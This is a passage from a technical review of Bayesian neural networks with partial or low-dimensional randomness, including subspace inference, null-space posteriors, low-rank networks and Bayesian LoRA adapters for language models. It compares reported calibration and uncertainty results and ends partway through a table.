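Using only five samples may have put the full network at a disadvantage. By Jensen's inequality, the expected NLL of an averaged prediction falls or stays the same as the number of samples grows. The improvement is usually larger when the samples disagree more, and samples from a network with more random weights may well disagree more. The comparison also lacks a deterministic network with temperature scaling, so part of the 0.028 gain on CIFAR-100 could come from a general drop in confidence that fitting a single temperature would also produce.

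### NLL and calibration error in these experiments

Sharma and colleagues mainly compare their image networks by NLL, which depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate the classes. On CIFAR-100, the fully random mean-field network was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the one with a random last block and output layer. Some of the difference in NLL could therefore come from worse classification, even if both networks were equally well calibrated.

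They plotted the ECE in an appendix, where their conclusions are more cautious. Under both Laplace and SWAG, the ECE rose as the images became more corrupted, and partial networks "can be better calibrated than fully stochastic ones". That is, some partial networks had a lower ECE, though not necessarily most. For mean-field inference, they also plotted more designs from a single training run on CIFAR-10 and noted that not every partial network performs well.

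The experiments are therefore strong evidence that one can match the NLL of a fully random network with far fewer random weights, but weaker evidence that doing so improves calibration.

### Networks with continuous depth

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues did report the ECE as a main result for their continuous-depth networks. A differential equation describes how the weights change from depth 0 at the input to depth 1 at the output, and adding noise to the equation makes the weights random. In the partial versions, the noise affects only part of the depth or only some of the weights. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with some ordinary networks for comparison.

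| Network | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, noise at every depth | 86.0% | 9.1% |
| Continuous, early noise that carries over to later weights | 85.3% | 3.6% |
| Continuous, early noise, later weights fixed | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| Continuous, late noise | 87.8% | 4.7% |
| Continuous, noise in some weights at every depth | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| 32-layer network, no random weights | 87.4% | 8.5% |
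| 32-layer network, last-layer Laplace | 92.1% | 3.0% |
| 32-layer network, mean-field | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.2% | 2.8% |

All the partial versions had a much lower ECE than the fully random one. But the fully random network trained for 300 passes through the data, and the partial ones for 100. When the fully random network trained for 100 passes, its ECE was 1.5% and its accuracy 69.9%. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues explain that its calibration gets worse as training continues, probably because it overfits and its uncertainty narrows. The gap in ECE in the table may therefore be due to either training length or randomness.

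They write that the version with early noise had a lower ECE than every baseline, but on CIFAR-10 the deep ensemble, last-layer Laplace and the 32-layer mean-field network all had lower ECEs than that version. On MNIST, an easy task, the partial versions had ECEs between 0.56% and 0.62% and the fully trained random network had 0.63%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

The drop in ECE from 8.5% for the 32-layer network without random weights to 3.0% for last-layer Laplace does not measure the effect of the Laplace approximation alone. Last-layer Laplace was also nearly five percentage points more accurate. Since the approximation hardly changes the predicted classes, the underlying networks must have differed in some other way. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took the plain network's figures from earlier work and added the Laplace result themselves.

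In the partial network with the lowest ECE, the later weights are random too, because they evolve from early weights that contain noise. When the later weights were fixed, the ECE rose from 3.6% to 5.3%, while accuracy improved by about two points.

In a further experiment, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues varied how much of the network's depth had noise. They found no correlation between this share and accuracy, ECE or entropy, and chose 10% because it was faster. The partial networks were also slightly better at recognising unfamiliar images, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the fully random network.

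### Networks with a few dozen random weights

Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested much smaller random parts. Their prior orders the units in each layer and gives later units smaller weights. Past the first layer, the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ has a prior variance proportional to $1/(ij)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$. The units therefore have different roles from the start, which provides a natural group to treat as random.

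The study compared three designs. In the "separate" design, a small Bayesian network runs beside an ordinary trained network, and their outputs are added. In the "output" design, some of the weights in the last layer are random. In the "mixed" design, the most important units in every layer are random. A unit's importance is the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias after training.

The main test was a simulation, repeated 100 times, with 100 training points from a sine curve with noise of standard deviation 1. The full network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and each partial design had either 13 or 46 random parameters. Carter and Sell knew the true curve, so they could measure coverage, which is how often the networks' intervals contained it. The mixed design had about the same coverage as the full network, and the other two had slightly worse coverage. Every partial design had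 better coverage with 46 random parameters than with 13.

The designs rank differently by NLL. Each range in the table covers the smaller and larger versions of a design, and the sampling times are for CIFAR-10.

| Design | NLL per case, simulation | NLL, CIFAR-10 | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random weights | not reported | 1.30 | none |
| Full | 0.572 | 2.09 | 7.3 hours |
| Separate | 0.548 to 0.557 | 1.34 | 1.3 to 1.5 hours |
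| Mixed | 0.567 to 0.576 | 1.77 to 1.96 | about 7 hours |
| Output | 0.560 | 1.37 to 1.54 | 8 minutes |

In the simulation, the separate design had the lowest NLL despite its poorer coverage. The noise is much larger than the uncertainty about the curve, so a network can be badly overconfident about the curve and still have a good NLL. Suppose a network's estimate of the curve has a typical error of 0.3, but the network assigns that estimate no uncertainty. It then predicts outcomes with a variance of 1 instead of 1.09, which raises the NLL by only 0.002 per case. The designs differ by up to 0.028, so most of that difference must come from the accuracy of their average predictions.

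Carter and Sell found that the separate design was also overconfident on real data about the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail. It gave the worst predictions, and the full network gave the best. The larger versions of the mixed and output designs were almost indistinguishable from the full network.

On CIFAR-10, no Bayesian version beat the trained deterministic network. The fully Bayesian version had a log loss of 2.09, not much better than the 2.30 from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. A partially Bayesian network could therefore look good here by staying close to the deterministic one. The mixed design, which had the best coverage in the simulation, saved almost no time because every step still required gradients through the whole network.

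### Last layer against all layers

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) compared last-layer and fully random versions of an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes. They used mean-field inference and measured how well the networks' uncertainty distinguished images in the training domain from photographs of house numbers.

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 92.5% and an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 91.5% and 0.892 for the fully random one. On CINIC-10, the last-layer version was again about one point more accurate, but its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.862. The last-layer networks used the settings that Klein and colleagues had tuned for the fully random ones, so tuning the last-layer networks separately might have narrowed this gap.

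They also tested a faster approximation for small processors. It passes a mean and a variance for each unit through the network instead of sampling weights, and treats the units' outputs as independent Gaussians. A prediction took 1,025 milliseconds with every layer random and 36 milliseconds with only the last layer random. After fine-tuning, the two had nearly equal AUROCs on CIFAR-10, 0.959 and 0.956. On CINIC-10, making only the last layer random lowered the AUROC from 0.783 to 0.602 and accuracy from 63.9% to 37.7%.

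These results concern ranking, and Klein and colleagues did not report the ECE or NLL. When they call a network "calibrated", they mean that they multiplied all its variances by a factor chosen to improve the detection of unfamiliar images. That procedure does not make the predicted probabilities match frequencies. The CINIC-10 results suggest that a random last layer can lose useful epistemic uncertainty on a harder task, even when it classifies familiar images slightly better.

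### Choosing which weights to make random

No rule for choosing which layers to make random holds across these methods. Random input and output layers worked well with Laplace but not with SWAG under strong corruption. With mean-field inference, a random input layer gave the best accuracy, while a random last block and output layer gave the best NLL, so the best choice also depended on the metric.

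A layer whose variation is informative under one method may add little but noise under another, because the methods give its weights different kinds of spread. Laplace derives the spread from the curvature of the loss around a trained solution, and SWAG derives it from the path of training. Joint variational training lets the deterministic weights adapt to the noise in the random ones. Rochussen's symmetry-breaking patterns offer a more general principle, but he tested them only with mean-field inference on two small regression problems.

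Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues suggest a longer random phase when the data are noisy or when there is little prior knowledge. Their experiment varying the share of random depth does not support a general benefit from more randomness, but it could not test how the best share depends on the data.

In practice, one has to use validation data to choose which weights to treat as random. This works if the validation data resemble the data the network will be used on, but it is less reliable under distribution shift. In the SWAG experiment, several designs beat the full network on clean images, and someone validating only on clean images could easily have chosen one that lost its advantage on corrupted images. For a trained network, last-layer Laplace is a reasonable first attempt because it takes little computation. It should be compared with temperature scaling on the same held-out data, and also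 on shifted data if available.

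## Bayesian inference in a low-dimensional subspace of the weights

Subspace inference restricts the weights to $w=\bar w+Pz$, where $\bar w$ is a trained solution and the columns of $P$ are $k$ directions in weight space. Only the $k$ numbers in $z$ have a posterior, so with five directions, a network of 36 million weights has only five random numbers. This makes accurate sampling practical. The difficulty is finding a few directions along which the networks make usefully different predictions.

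### Directions from the training path

Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, take the directions from the path that the weights follow late in training. They start from a trained network and continue stochastic gradient descent with a high, constant learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around the solution. They save a copy of the weights after every pass through the data and average these copies to get $\bar w$. They then subtract $\bar w$ from each of the last 20 copies and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the copies vary most. These directions, scaled by how much the weights varied along them, form the columns of $P$.

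The remaining steps are ordinary Bayesian model averaging over the networks with weights $\bar w+Pz$, with a Gaussian prior on $z$ centred on zero.

Izmailov and colleagues mostly use elliptical slice sampling. This method draws a random point from the prior and constructs an ellipse through that point and the current $z$. It then tries points on the ellipse, moving closer to the current $z$ after each failure, until it finds one whose likelihood exceeds a random threshold. It needs no gradients and has no settings to tune.

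Finding the directions adds little computation. For an image classifier with 36 million weights, the principal component analysis took four minutes on a laptop, while training the network took about eight hours on a graphics processor.

SWAG uses the same kind of path, but it also takes the width of its Gaussian from the path. Subspace inference uses the path only to choose $\bar w$ and $P$, and computes the spread of $z$ from the likelihood. On a 164-layer classifier, Izmailov and colleagues found that SWAG overestimated the variance along the leading direction.

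### Comparing subspaces

The simplest alternative is to choose the directions at random, but to first order a random direction hardly affects any particular output. In a space of 36 million dimensions, a step in a random direction typically changes an output by about 1/6,000 as much as an equally long step along that output's gradient.

A more elaborate alternative uses two networks trained from different random starting weights. One can usually find a curve between the two solutions along which the training loss stays low. The curve's endpoints and midpoint define a plane, and $z$ gives a position in that plane. Building this "curve subspace" takes roughly three times as much computation as training one network. Dubovik and colleagues, who fine-tune language models, instead take their directions from the pretrained weights.

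Izmailov and colleagues compared the three subspaces on a small regression problem with three separate clusters of data. Uncertainty hardly grew away from the data in the random subspace. It grew in the principal component subspace, and it adapted best to the gaps between clusters in the curve subspace. The posterior in the curve subspace followed the bend of the low-loss path, a shape that elliptical slice sampling could fit but variational inference could not.

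They found the same order on CIFAR-100 with the 164-layer classifier. The table adds three baselines from the same paper. The single network has weights $\bar w$.

| Method | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.737 | 80.2% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.677 | 80.2% |
| SWAG | 0.708 | 79.9% |
| Random subspace | 0.686 | 80.2% |
| Principal-component subspace | 0.665 | 80.5% |
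| Curve subspace | 0.649 | 81.6% |

The random subspace lowered the NLL by 0.051 without improving accuracy, but temperature scaling lowered it by 0.060. The gain from random directions may therefore come only from a general drop in confidence. The curve subspace had a lower NLL and higher accuracy, so its networks must have differed in more useful ways.

The NLL of 0.665 for principal components is somewhat uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 0.6858 for what appears to be the same experiment. That value is identical to the random subspace's result and would be worse than temperature scaling. The accuracy is the same in both tables, so 0.6858 is probably a copying error. Variational inference in the principal-component subspace had an NLL of 0.664, which also supports the lower figure.

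Across six combinations of data set and architecture, variational inference in the principal-component subspace had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in five cases and than SWAG in three. A posterior over a few numbers can therefore match one over all the weights, but these comparisons do not include the ECE.

The regression experiments provide more direct evidence about calibration. On data about the control of an aircraft's elevators, the ordinary network's 95% intervals contained 85.7% of the test outcomes, and sampling in the principal-component subspace raised this to 94.4%. On data about the strength of concrete, coverage rose from 86.4% to 94.1%. Where the ordinary network's coverage was already close to 95%, the intervals sometimes became slightly too wide. On data about naval engines, for example, coverage went from 94.8% to 97.8%.

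### Why the posterior is too narrow

These results do not come from the ordinary posterior over $z$. With tens of thousands of training cases and only a few unknowns, that posterior concentrates so tightly that the sampled networks are almost identical. Izmailov and colleagues therefore used the tempered posterior

$$p_T(z\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid z)^{1/T}\,p(z),$$

with $T=5{,}000$ for the random and principal-component subspaces and $T=10{,}000$ for the curve subspace. This is a power posterior with $\eta=1/T$. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so at $T=5{,}000$ they count as only ten.

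Suppose the prior variance of a coordinate is 1 and each image adds 1 to its posterior precision. The ordinary posterior then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50{,}001}\approx0.0045$. At $T=5{,}000$ the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{11}\approx0.30$, or 67 times as large.

In the full weight space of a large network, the posterior is as wide as the prior in the many directions that the data do not constrain. A five-dimensional subspace may contain none of these directions. Principal components are especially unlikely to be among them, because they tend to align with the directions in which the training loss curves most sharply. Fixing the directions outside the subspace removes their contribution to the predictive variance, as the variance inequality for partial networks implies.

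A better sampler would not help, because the exact posterior is narrow too. It describes uncertainty about which network in a five-dimensional slice fits best, and 50,000 images leave little uncertainty about that. The slice almost certainly does not contain the true process, so the model is also misspecified. Izmailov and colleagues stress that the subspace model is a different model from the original network, not a new description of it.

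The temperatures were chosen by cross-validation on one architecture and reused for the other image classifiers. On the 164-layer classifier, values between 1,000 and 10,000 all worked well. Near $T=1$ the model average was no better than ordinary training, and as $T$ grew the predictions became steadily less confident. The temperature affected the NLL more than the accuracy, so it works partly like the temperature in temperature scaling, although the subspace still determines which inputs lose the most confidence.

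Tempering this strong makes the result hard to interpret as a Bayesian posterior. The spread of $z$ no longer follows from updating the prior on the data, so neither the log-loss bound nor calibration on average over the prior applies. Even without tempering, building the subspace from the same training labels would have broken the assumptions behind both. Tempering also increases the prior's influence. In the example above, cutting the prior variance from 1 to 0.1 hardly changes the ordinary posterior, but it lowers the variance of the tempered posterior from 1/11 to 1/20.

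Wenzel and colleagues needed the opposite change, a cold posterior that sharpened the distribution over all the weights. A temperature that improves predictions for one set of random weights may therefore not help with another.

### Variance in the null space

The opposite choice is to fix the weights in every direction that affects the training predictions and let them vary in the rest. The Fisher information matrix measures how much the predicted probabilities on the training inputs change when the weights move slightly, and its null space contains the directions in which these probabilities do not change to first order.

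Take the linearised network, and let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of every output on every training input. With Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ and a prior variance of $\sigma^2$ for each weight, the posterior precision is $\sigma^{-2}I+s^{-2}J^\top J$. As $s$ tends to zero, the variance vanishes in every direction that changes a training output and stays at $\sigma^2$ in the others. If the trained weights $\hat w$ fit the data perfectly, the limit is

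$$w\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\hat w,\;\sigma^2(I-\Pi)\bigr),$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the space spanned by the rows of $J$. This is an exact posterior, but only for a linear model with noiseless labels.

The earlier example with two weights shows how this differs from subspace inference. Its one training case constrains the direction $(1,1)$ in weight space but not $(1,-1)$. The table gives the variance of the output when the weights can vary in one or both of these directions.

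| Features of the input | Only the constrained direction | Only the null direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $(2,1)$ | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Principal components tend to favour the constrained direction, but a subspace along that direction gives zero predictive variance for the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$. The null direction provides all of the variance for that input and none for the training case. In this example, the variances from the two directions add up to the variance under the full posterior.

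For a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, $J$ has 500,000 rows, so its null space has at least 10.5 million dimensions. A basis for this space is too large to store, and the standard formula for the projection, $\Pi=J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J$, requires inverting a matrix that takes up a terabyte.

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2025) avoid this with alternating projections. A direction leaves all the training predictions unchanged only if it does so for every batch of training data. They therefore draw a random vector, remove the part that would change the predictions on one batch, do the same for the next batch, and keep cycling through the data. Each step can bring back a little of what an earlier step removed, but by a theorem of John von Neumann the process converges to the projection onto the null space common to all batches. With 100 images per batch and ten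 classes, each step uses a matrix of only 1,000 by 1,000. For a network with far more weights than training outputs, each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of ordinary training. Adding the projected vector to $\hat w$ gives one sampled network.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) skip the sampling and compute the variance of a prediction directly. For an input whose outputs have gradients $J(x)$, the total variance over the outputs is

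$$\sigma^2\bigl(\|J(x)\|^2-\|J(x)U\|^2\bigr),$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $J$. In practice, they keep only the $k$ directions with the largest Fisher eigenvalues, because the eigenvalues fall off quickly. The Lanczos algorithm finds these directions by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Fisher matrix, which it never has to store. But 100 directions for 11 million weights would still take up 4.4 gigabytes.

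They therefore compress each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. This compression, called sketching, uses a random linear map to produce a vector with far fewer entries while approximately preserving lengths and angles. With sketches of 100,000 numbers, the stored data shrink to about 84 megabytes. The sketch size needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, so the savings are greatest for large networks.

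The sampled version had little effect on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The loss-preserving variant keeps only the loss on each training case fixed, rather than every output.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.422 |
| Null-space posterior | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.422 |
| Loss-preserving variant | 85.5% | 70.1% | 2.643 |
| SWAG | 86.5% | 91.4% | 0.445 |
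| Random last layer | 89.4% | 94.4% | 0.406 |
| Diagonal posterior | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0.465 |

The null-space posterior matched the MAP estimate in every column, so it was also overconfident by 5.8 percentage points. This is expected if the test images resemble the training images, because the method is designed to leave predictions on the training images unchanged. The loss-preserving variant had a worse NLL than the 2.303 obtained by giving all ten classes equal probability.

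The ECEs reported with these results, such as 0.703 for the MAP estimate, cannot be correct under the usual definition. An ECE is at most the error rate plus one minus the mean confidence, which for this network is $0.106+0.048=0.154$. The accuracy and confidence columns are therefore better evidence about calibration, and they do not support the developers' claim that the posterior's calibration is state of the art. The developers also claim state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs, but these results are on ordinary test images and cannot test that claim.

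### Scoring uncertainty and averaging predictions

The null space contains the directions that made Bayesian averages fail on noisy images, including changes to the weights on pixels that are black in every training image. A null-space posterior gives these weights their full prior variance.

Whether this is harmful depends on how the spread is used. Suppose a linear classifier gives a test image a logit of 4 for the correct class, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 appears in 100 pixels that were always black in training. If the weight on each of these pixels has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the logit has a standard deviation of about 3. A single sampled classifier then has a 9% chance of choosing the wrong class. The mean logit is still 4, so the averaged prediction keeps the correct class, but its confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.87, which is reasonable for a badly damaged image.

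In a deep network without linearisation, the errors do not cancel in this way, and the averaged prediction can become much less accurate. One can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the MAP prediction and using the variance only to score how unfamiliar the input is. The sketched Lanczos method computes such a score.

Doubling the prior variance doubles every score used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The inputs keep the same ranking and the AUROC is unchanged, so the choice of prior scale doesn't matter for detection. But it does affect the averaged probabilities. In the example, doubling the variance would lower the confidence from 0.87 to 0.80, and only labelled data from similar conditions could show which figure is better calibrated. Good detection of unfamiliar inputs is therefore no evidence that the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

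The score can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If the gradients for a new image are combinations of the gradients for the training images, the null-space variance is zero even if the image belongs to none of the classes.

Like SWAG, averaging over principal components is less affected by noise in unused pixels, because the weights on those pixels hardly move along the training path. But the posterior over $z$ then gives no specific sign that the noise is there.

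### Singular Bayesian networks

Subspace inference and null-space posteriors both begin with a trained network. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a restricted posterior from the start. They write each weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns as

$$W=AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows, $B$ has $n$ rows, and both have $r$ columns. Mean-field variational inference then fits a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 128 by 128 with $r=15$, this means 3,840 random numbers instead of 16,384.

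The product has rank at most $r$, and matrices of such low rank have zero volume in the space of all matrices. Statisticians call a distribution singular when it puts all its probability on a set of zero volume, hence the name. The set is curved, unlike the flat subspaces above, because the sum of two matrices of rank $r$ can have higher rank.

The factorisation also makes the weights correlated, even though the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent. For example, if $r=1$, then $W_{11}=a_1b_1$ and $W_{12}=a_1b_2$. If each factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, these two weights have a correlation of $0.1/0.21\approx0.48$ because they share $a_1$. Ordinary mean-field inference would set this correlation to zero.

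Toure and Stephens prove two results about the loss, not about calibration. The first is that restricting the rank has little effect on the loss if the singular values of the best unrestricted matrix fall off quickly. The second is a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss for new data that improves as the rank falls. For a trained LSTM (a network for sequences), the bound is informative only up to a rank of about 11, but the LSTM in their pollution experiment used ranks of 14 and 20.

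They tested the method on three tasks, each with a set of unfamiliar inputs. One network predicted deaths in intensive care from adult patients' records, and the unfamiliar inputs were records of newborns. Another classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with news articles as the unfamiliar inputs. The third forecast air pollution in Beijing, with data from Guangzhou as the unfamiliar inputs. In the table, "rank-1" is an earlier method that multiplies a fixed weight matrix by random factors. The AUROC measures how well each method's uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

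| Method | NLL, patients | AUROC, newborns | NLL, reviews | AUROC, news | ECE, pollution | AUROC, Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.284 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.500 | not reported | 0.500 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 0.300 | 0.738 | 0.434 | 0.657 | 0.317 | 0.730 |
| Full-rank mean-field | 0.401 | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.111 | 0.492 |
| Low-rank | 0.433 | 0.802 | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.114 | 0.710 |
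| Rank-1 | 0.317 | 0.705 | 0.507 | 0.613 | 0.307 | 0.580 |
| SWAG | 0.359 | 0.634 | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.216 | 0.585 |

The evidence on predicted probabilities mostly goes against the low-rank network. On the patient data, it had the highest NLL in the table, and the single network had the lowest. On the reviews, the single network, the deep ensemble and the rank-1 method all had a lower NLL than the low-rank network. In the pollution forecasts, the full-rank network had the best ECE, although its lead of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between runs.

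The low-rank network was better at ranking inputs. It had the highest AUROC for newborns and came second to the deep ensemble on the other two tasks. Its lead over the full-rank network was large for Guangzhou but only 0.032 for newborns, where the full-rank figure has a spread of 0.051 over five runs. The single network's AUROC of 0.5 is not a fair baseline, because the scores measure disagreement between sampled networks, which is always zero when there is only one. The entropy of its predictions might have detected some of the unfamiliar inputs.

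Ranking predictions by uncertainty also helps when a system can decline to answer. When Toure and Stephens discarded the 20% of pollution forecasts with the highest uncertainty, the low-rank network's average error on the rest was 17.4% lower, the largest improvement of any method they compared.

The low-rank network uses substantially less memory. For the review classifier, it had 1.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 19.8 million for the full-rank network and 49.6 million for the ensemble. It trained in 8 minutes, while the full-rank network took 23. In a controlled benchmark, however, a pass through the data took 5.9 seconds with low rank and 6.5 seconds with full rank, so most of the difference in training time must have come from something other than the speed of each pass.

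The low-rank method also needs tuning. Its training objective multiplies the KL term by a factor $\beta$, which users have to adjust on validation data along with the rank. Toure and Stephens note that a higher $\beta$ may improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsen predictions on familiar ones. The $\beta$ that works best for detection may therefore give poor predicted probabilities.

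## Bayesian low-rank adapters for large language models

Even a mean-field posterior needs two numbers per weight, which would double the memory for a language model with billions of weights. Most Bayesian work on these models therefore keeps the pretrained weights fixed and puts the posterior on the adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to fit the model to a new task.

### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

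Most tests of these methods use multiple-choice questions. The evaluator keeps only the model's next-token scores for the answer letters and converts them into probabilities (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*). ECE and NLL can then be computed as for an ordinary classifier.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can make a model's answers more accurate but its probabilities worse. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 640 questions from Winogrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two names or nouns. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 76.0%, but the NLL also rose, from 1.656 to 2.614. Always giving both answers 50% would have scored 0.693. The model was already overconfident on Winogrande before fine-tuning, since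 its accuracy was close to chance and its NLL was far above 0.693, although Dubovik and colleagues write that pretrained models are often relatively well calibrated.

The training loss explains the overconfidence. If the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a margin $m$, the log loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.127 at $m=2$ and 0.000045 at $m=10$. Once the model answers every training question correctly, training can still lower the loss by increasing all the margins. But when the model gets a new question wrong by a margin of 10, the loss is 10 nats. After training on only 160 questions, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 28.3% of the test questions and had an NLL of 3.03. If its right answers added almost nothing to the NLL, the loss on its wrong answers averaged about 10.7 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 45,000.

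Models also tend to make more passes over small training sets. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues normally trained for 5,000 steps with four questions per step, which is about 125 passes over the 160-question training set but only about two over their largest Winogrande training set, which has 10,234 questions.

### The adapter as the random part

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, by

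$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r=8$, then $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People usually adapt only some of a model's matrices, such as two of those in each attention layer.

A Bayesian adapter has a posterior over some or all of the entries of $A$ and $B$. Its prediction is usually an average over about ten sampled adapters.

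The adapter suits Bayesian inference because it is small and because the pretrained weights are fixed before the fine-tuning labels are used. The bound on total log loss therefore applies to exact averaging over the whole adapter, as long as the pretraining data did not include the same questions. In practice all the methods are approximate, and several also fit some of the adapter's weights to the labels instead of averaging over them.

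### What each method makes random

Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) trains the adapter as usual and then computes a Laplace approximation for $A$ and $B$. For the matrix above, a full covariance would have 4.3 billion entries, so the method approximates it using two smaller factors per adapter matrix. The factor for the inputs to $A$ still has as many entries as $W_0$, so Laplace-LoRA stores only a low-rank approximation of that factor. Every prediction requires gradients because the method linearises the network around the trained adapter.

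BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop), also from 2024, uses mean-field variational inference. It learns a single value for each entry of $B$ and a Gaussian for each entry of $A$, and trains both together. Samplawski and colleagues estimate that this requires about 40% more trainable parameters than ordinary LoRA.

Their own method, ScalaBL, cuts this cost by placing a vector $s$ of $r$ random numbers between the two factors:

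$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{r}s_j\,b_ja_j^\top,$$

where $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j^\top$ a row of $A$. Training fits $A$ and $B$ as usual, along with a mean and a variance for each $s_j$. With $r=8$ this adds 16 parameters per adapter. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they used, has 57 adapters in their set-up, so the total is 912, compared with more than a million for BLoB. The number does not depend on the width of the matrices. They also ran ScalaBL on a model with 32 billion weights, while earlier work had stopped at 7 billion.

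The saving limits the posterior to the strength of each component $b_ja_j^\top$, with its direction fixed. For example, if an adapter has $r=1$, $b=1$ and $a=(1,0)$, and $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the output has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the input $(1,0)$ and zero for the input $(0,1)$. If the entries of $A$ are random instead, as in BLoB, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the output has that standard deviation for both inputs.

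Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an adapter that has already been trained. It uses a singular value decomposition to rewrite $BA$ as $B'A'$, where the columns of $B'$ are perpendicular with lengths $s_1,\dots,s_r$, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma/s_j$ to row $j$ of $A'$. Multiplying by $B'$ cancels the $s_j$, so the noise in the product is equally large in all $r$ directions. The whole model shares one value of $\sigma$, and TFB uses binary search to find the largest value that keeps the loss on a chosen data set almost unchanged.

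In the *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, that data set is the training set and the tolerance is 0.3%. This tolerance is strict for an overfitted adapter. If a training answer is right by a large margin $m$, its loss is about $e^{-m}$, and adding noise with variance $v$ to the margin multiplies the loss by $e^{v/2}$. A 0.3% tolerance therefore allows a standard deviation of only about 0.08 in the margin, which hardly changes a confident prediction. The noise may be larger on new questions, but the search does not ensure this.

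*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both LoRA factors, $A$ and $B$, random. For each factor, it learns a distribution over a small "inducing" matrix. Fixed-size projections expand each draw of this matrix into a draw of the factor, with added Gaussian noise. A normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution, allows the inducing matrix to have a non-Gaussian posterior. If that posterior shrinks to a point and the added noise vanishes, the update becomes an ordinary LoRA update.

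They report about 0.42 million extra parameters, 1.2 times the training time of LoRA, and reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL. These are the largest reductions they found, so they are weak evidence of the reduction on a typical task. They also trained with label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over the possible outputs. Label smoothing makes a network less confident even without a posterior, so the reductions isolate the effect of the posterior only if the baseline had the same smoothing.

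Dubovik and colleagues go further than ScalaBL and fix both outer matrices. Their update is

$$W=W_0+ARB,$$

where $A$ is now the left factor. They compute $A$ and $B$ from the pretrained weights, keep them fixed, and train only the $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$ between them. This is a form of subspace inference. They fit the posterior over $R$ with either SWAG or a Laplace approximation.

The table compares the methods for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with $r=8$.

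| Method | Random numbers | What describes their spread | When it is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 65,536 | Low-rank curvature factors | After training |
| BLoB | 32,768 | 32,768 variances | During training |
| ScalaBL | 8 | 8 variances | During training |
| TFB | 32,768 | One noise scale for the whole model | After training, by search |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 65,536 | Two inducing matrices, with 128 entries in total if each is 8 by 8, and added noise | During training |
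| Projected subspace, Laplace | 64 | Two 8 by 8 curvature factors | After training |

### How much the choice of subspace matters

Dubovik and colleagues compared four ways of choosing $A$ and $B$. The first takes the leading singular vectors of $W_0$, which give the best rank-$r$ approximation of $W_0$. The second, whitened singular value decomposition, best preserves the layer's outputs on the training inputs, so it gives more weight to directions in which those inputs vary a lot. The third uses cosine waves, as image compression does, and the fourth uses random directions.

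They combined each projection with a diagonal Laplace posterior over $R$ and, separately, with a Kronecker one that includes correlations. The table gives their results for LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on the four-choice school science questions in ARC-Easy. The rank is 64, and the accuracies are for the Kronecker posterior.

| Projection | Accuracy | NLL, diagonal | NLL, Kronecker | ECE, diagonal | ECE, Kronecker |
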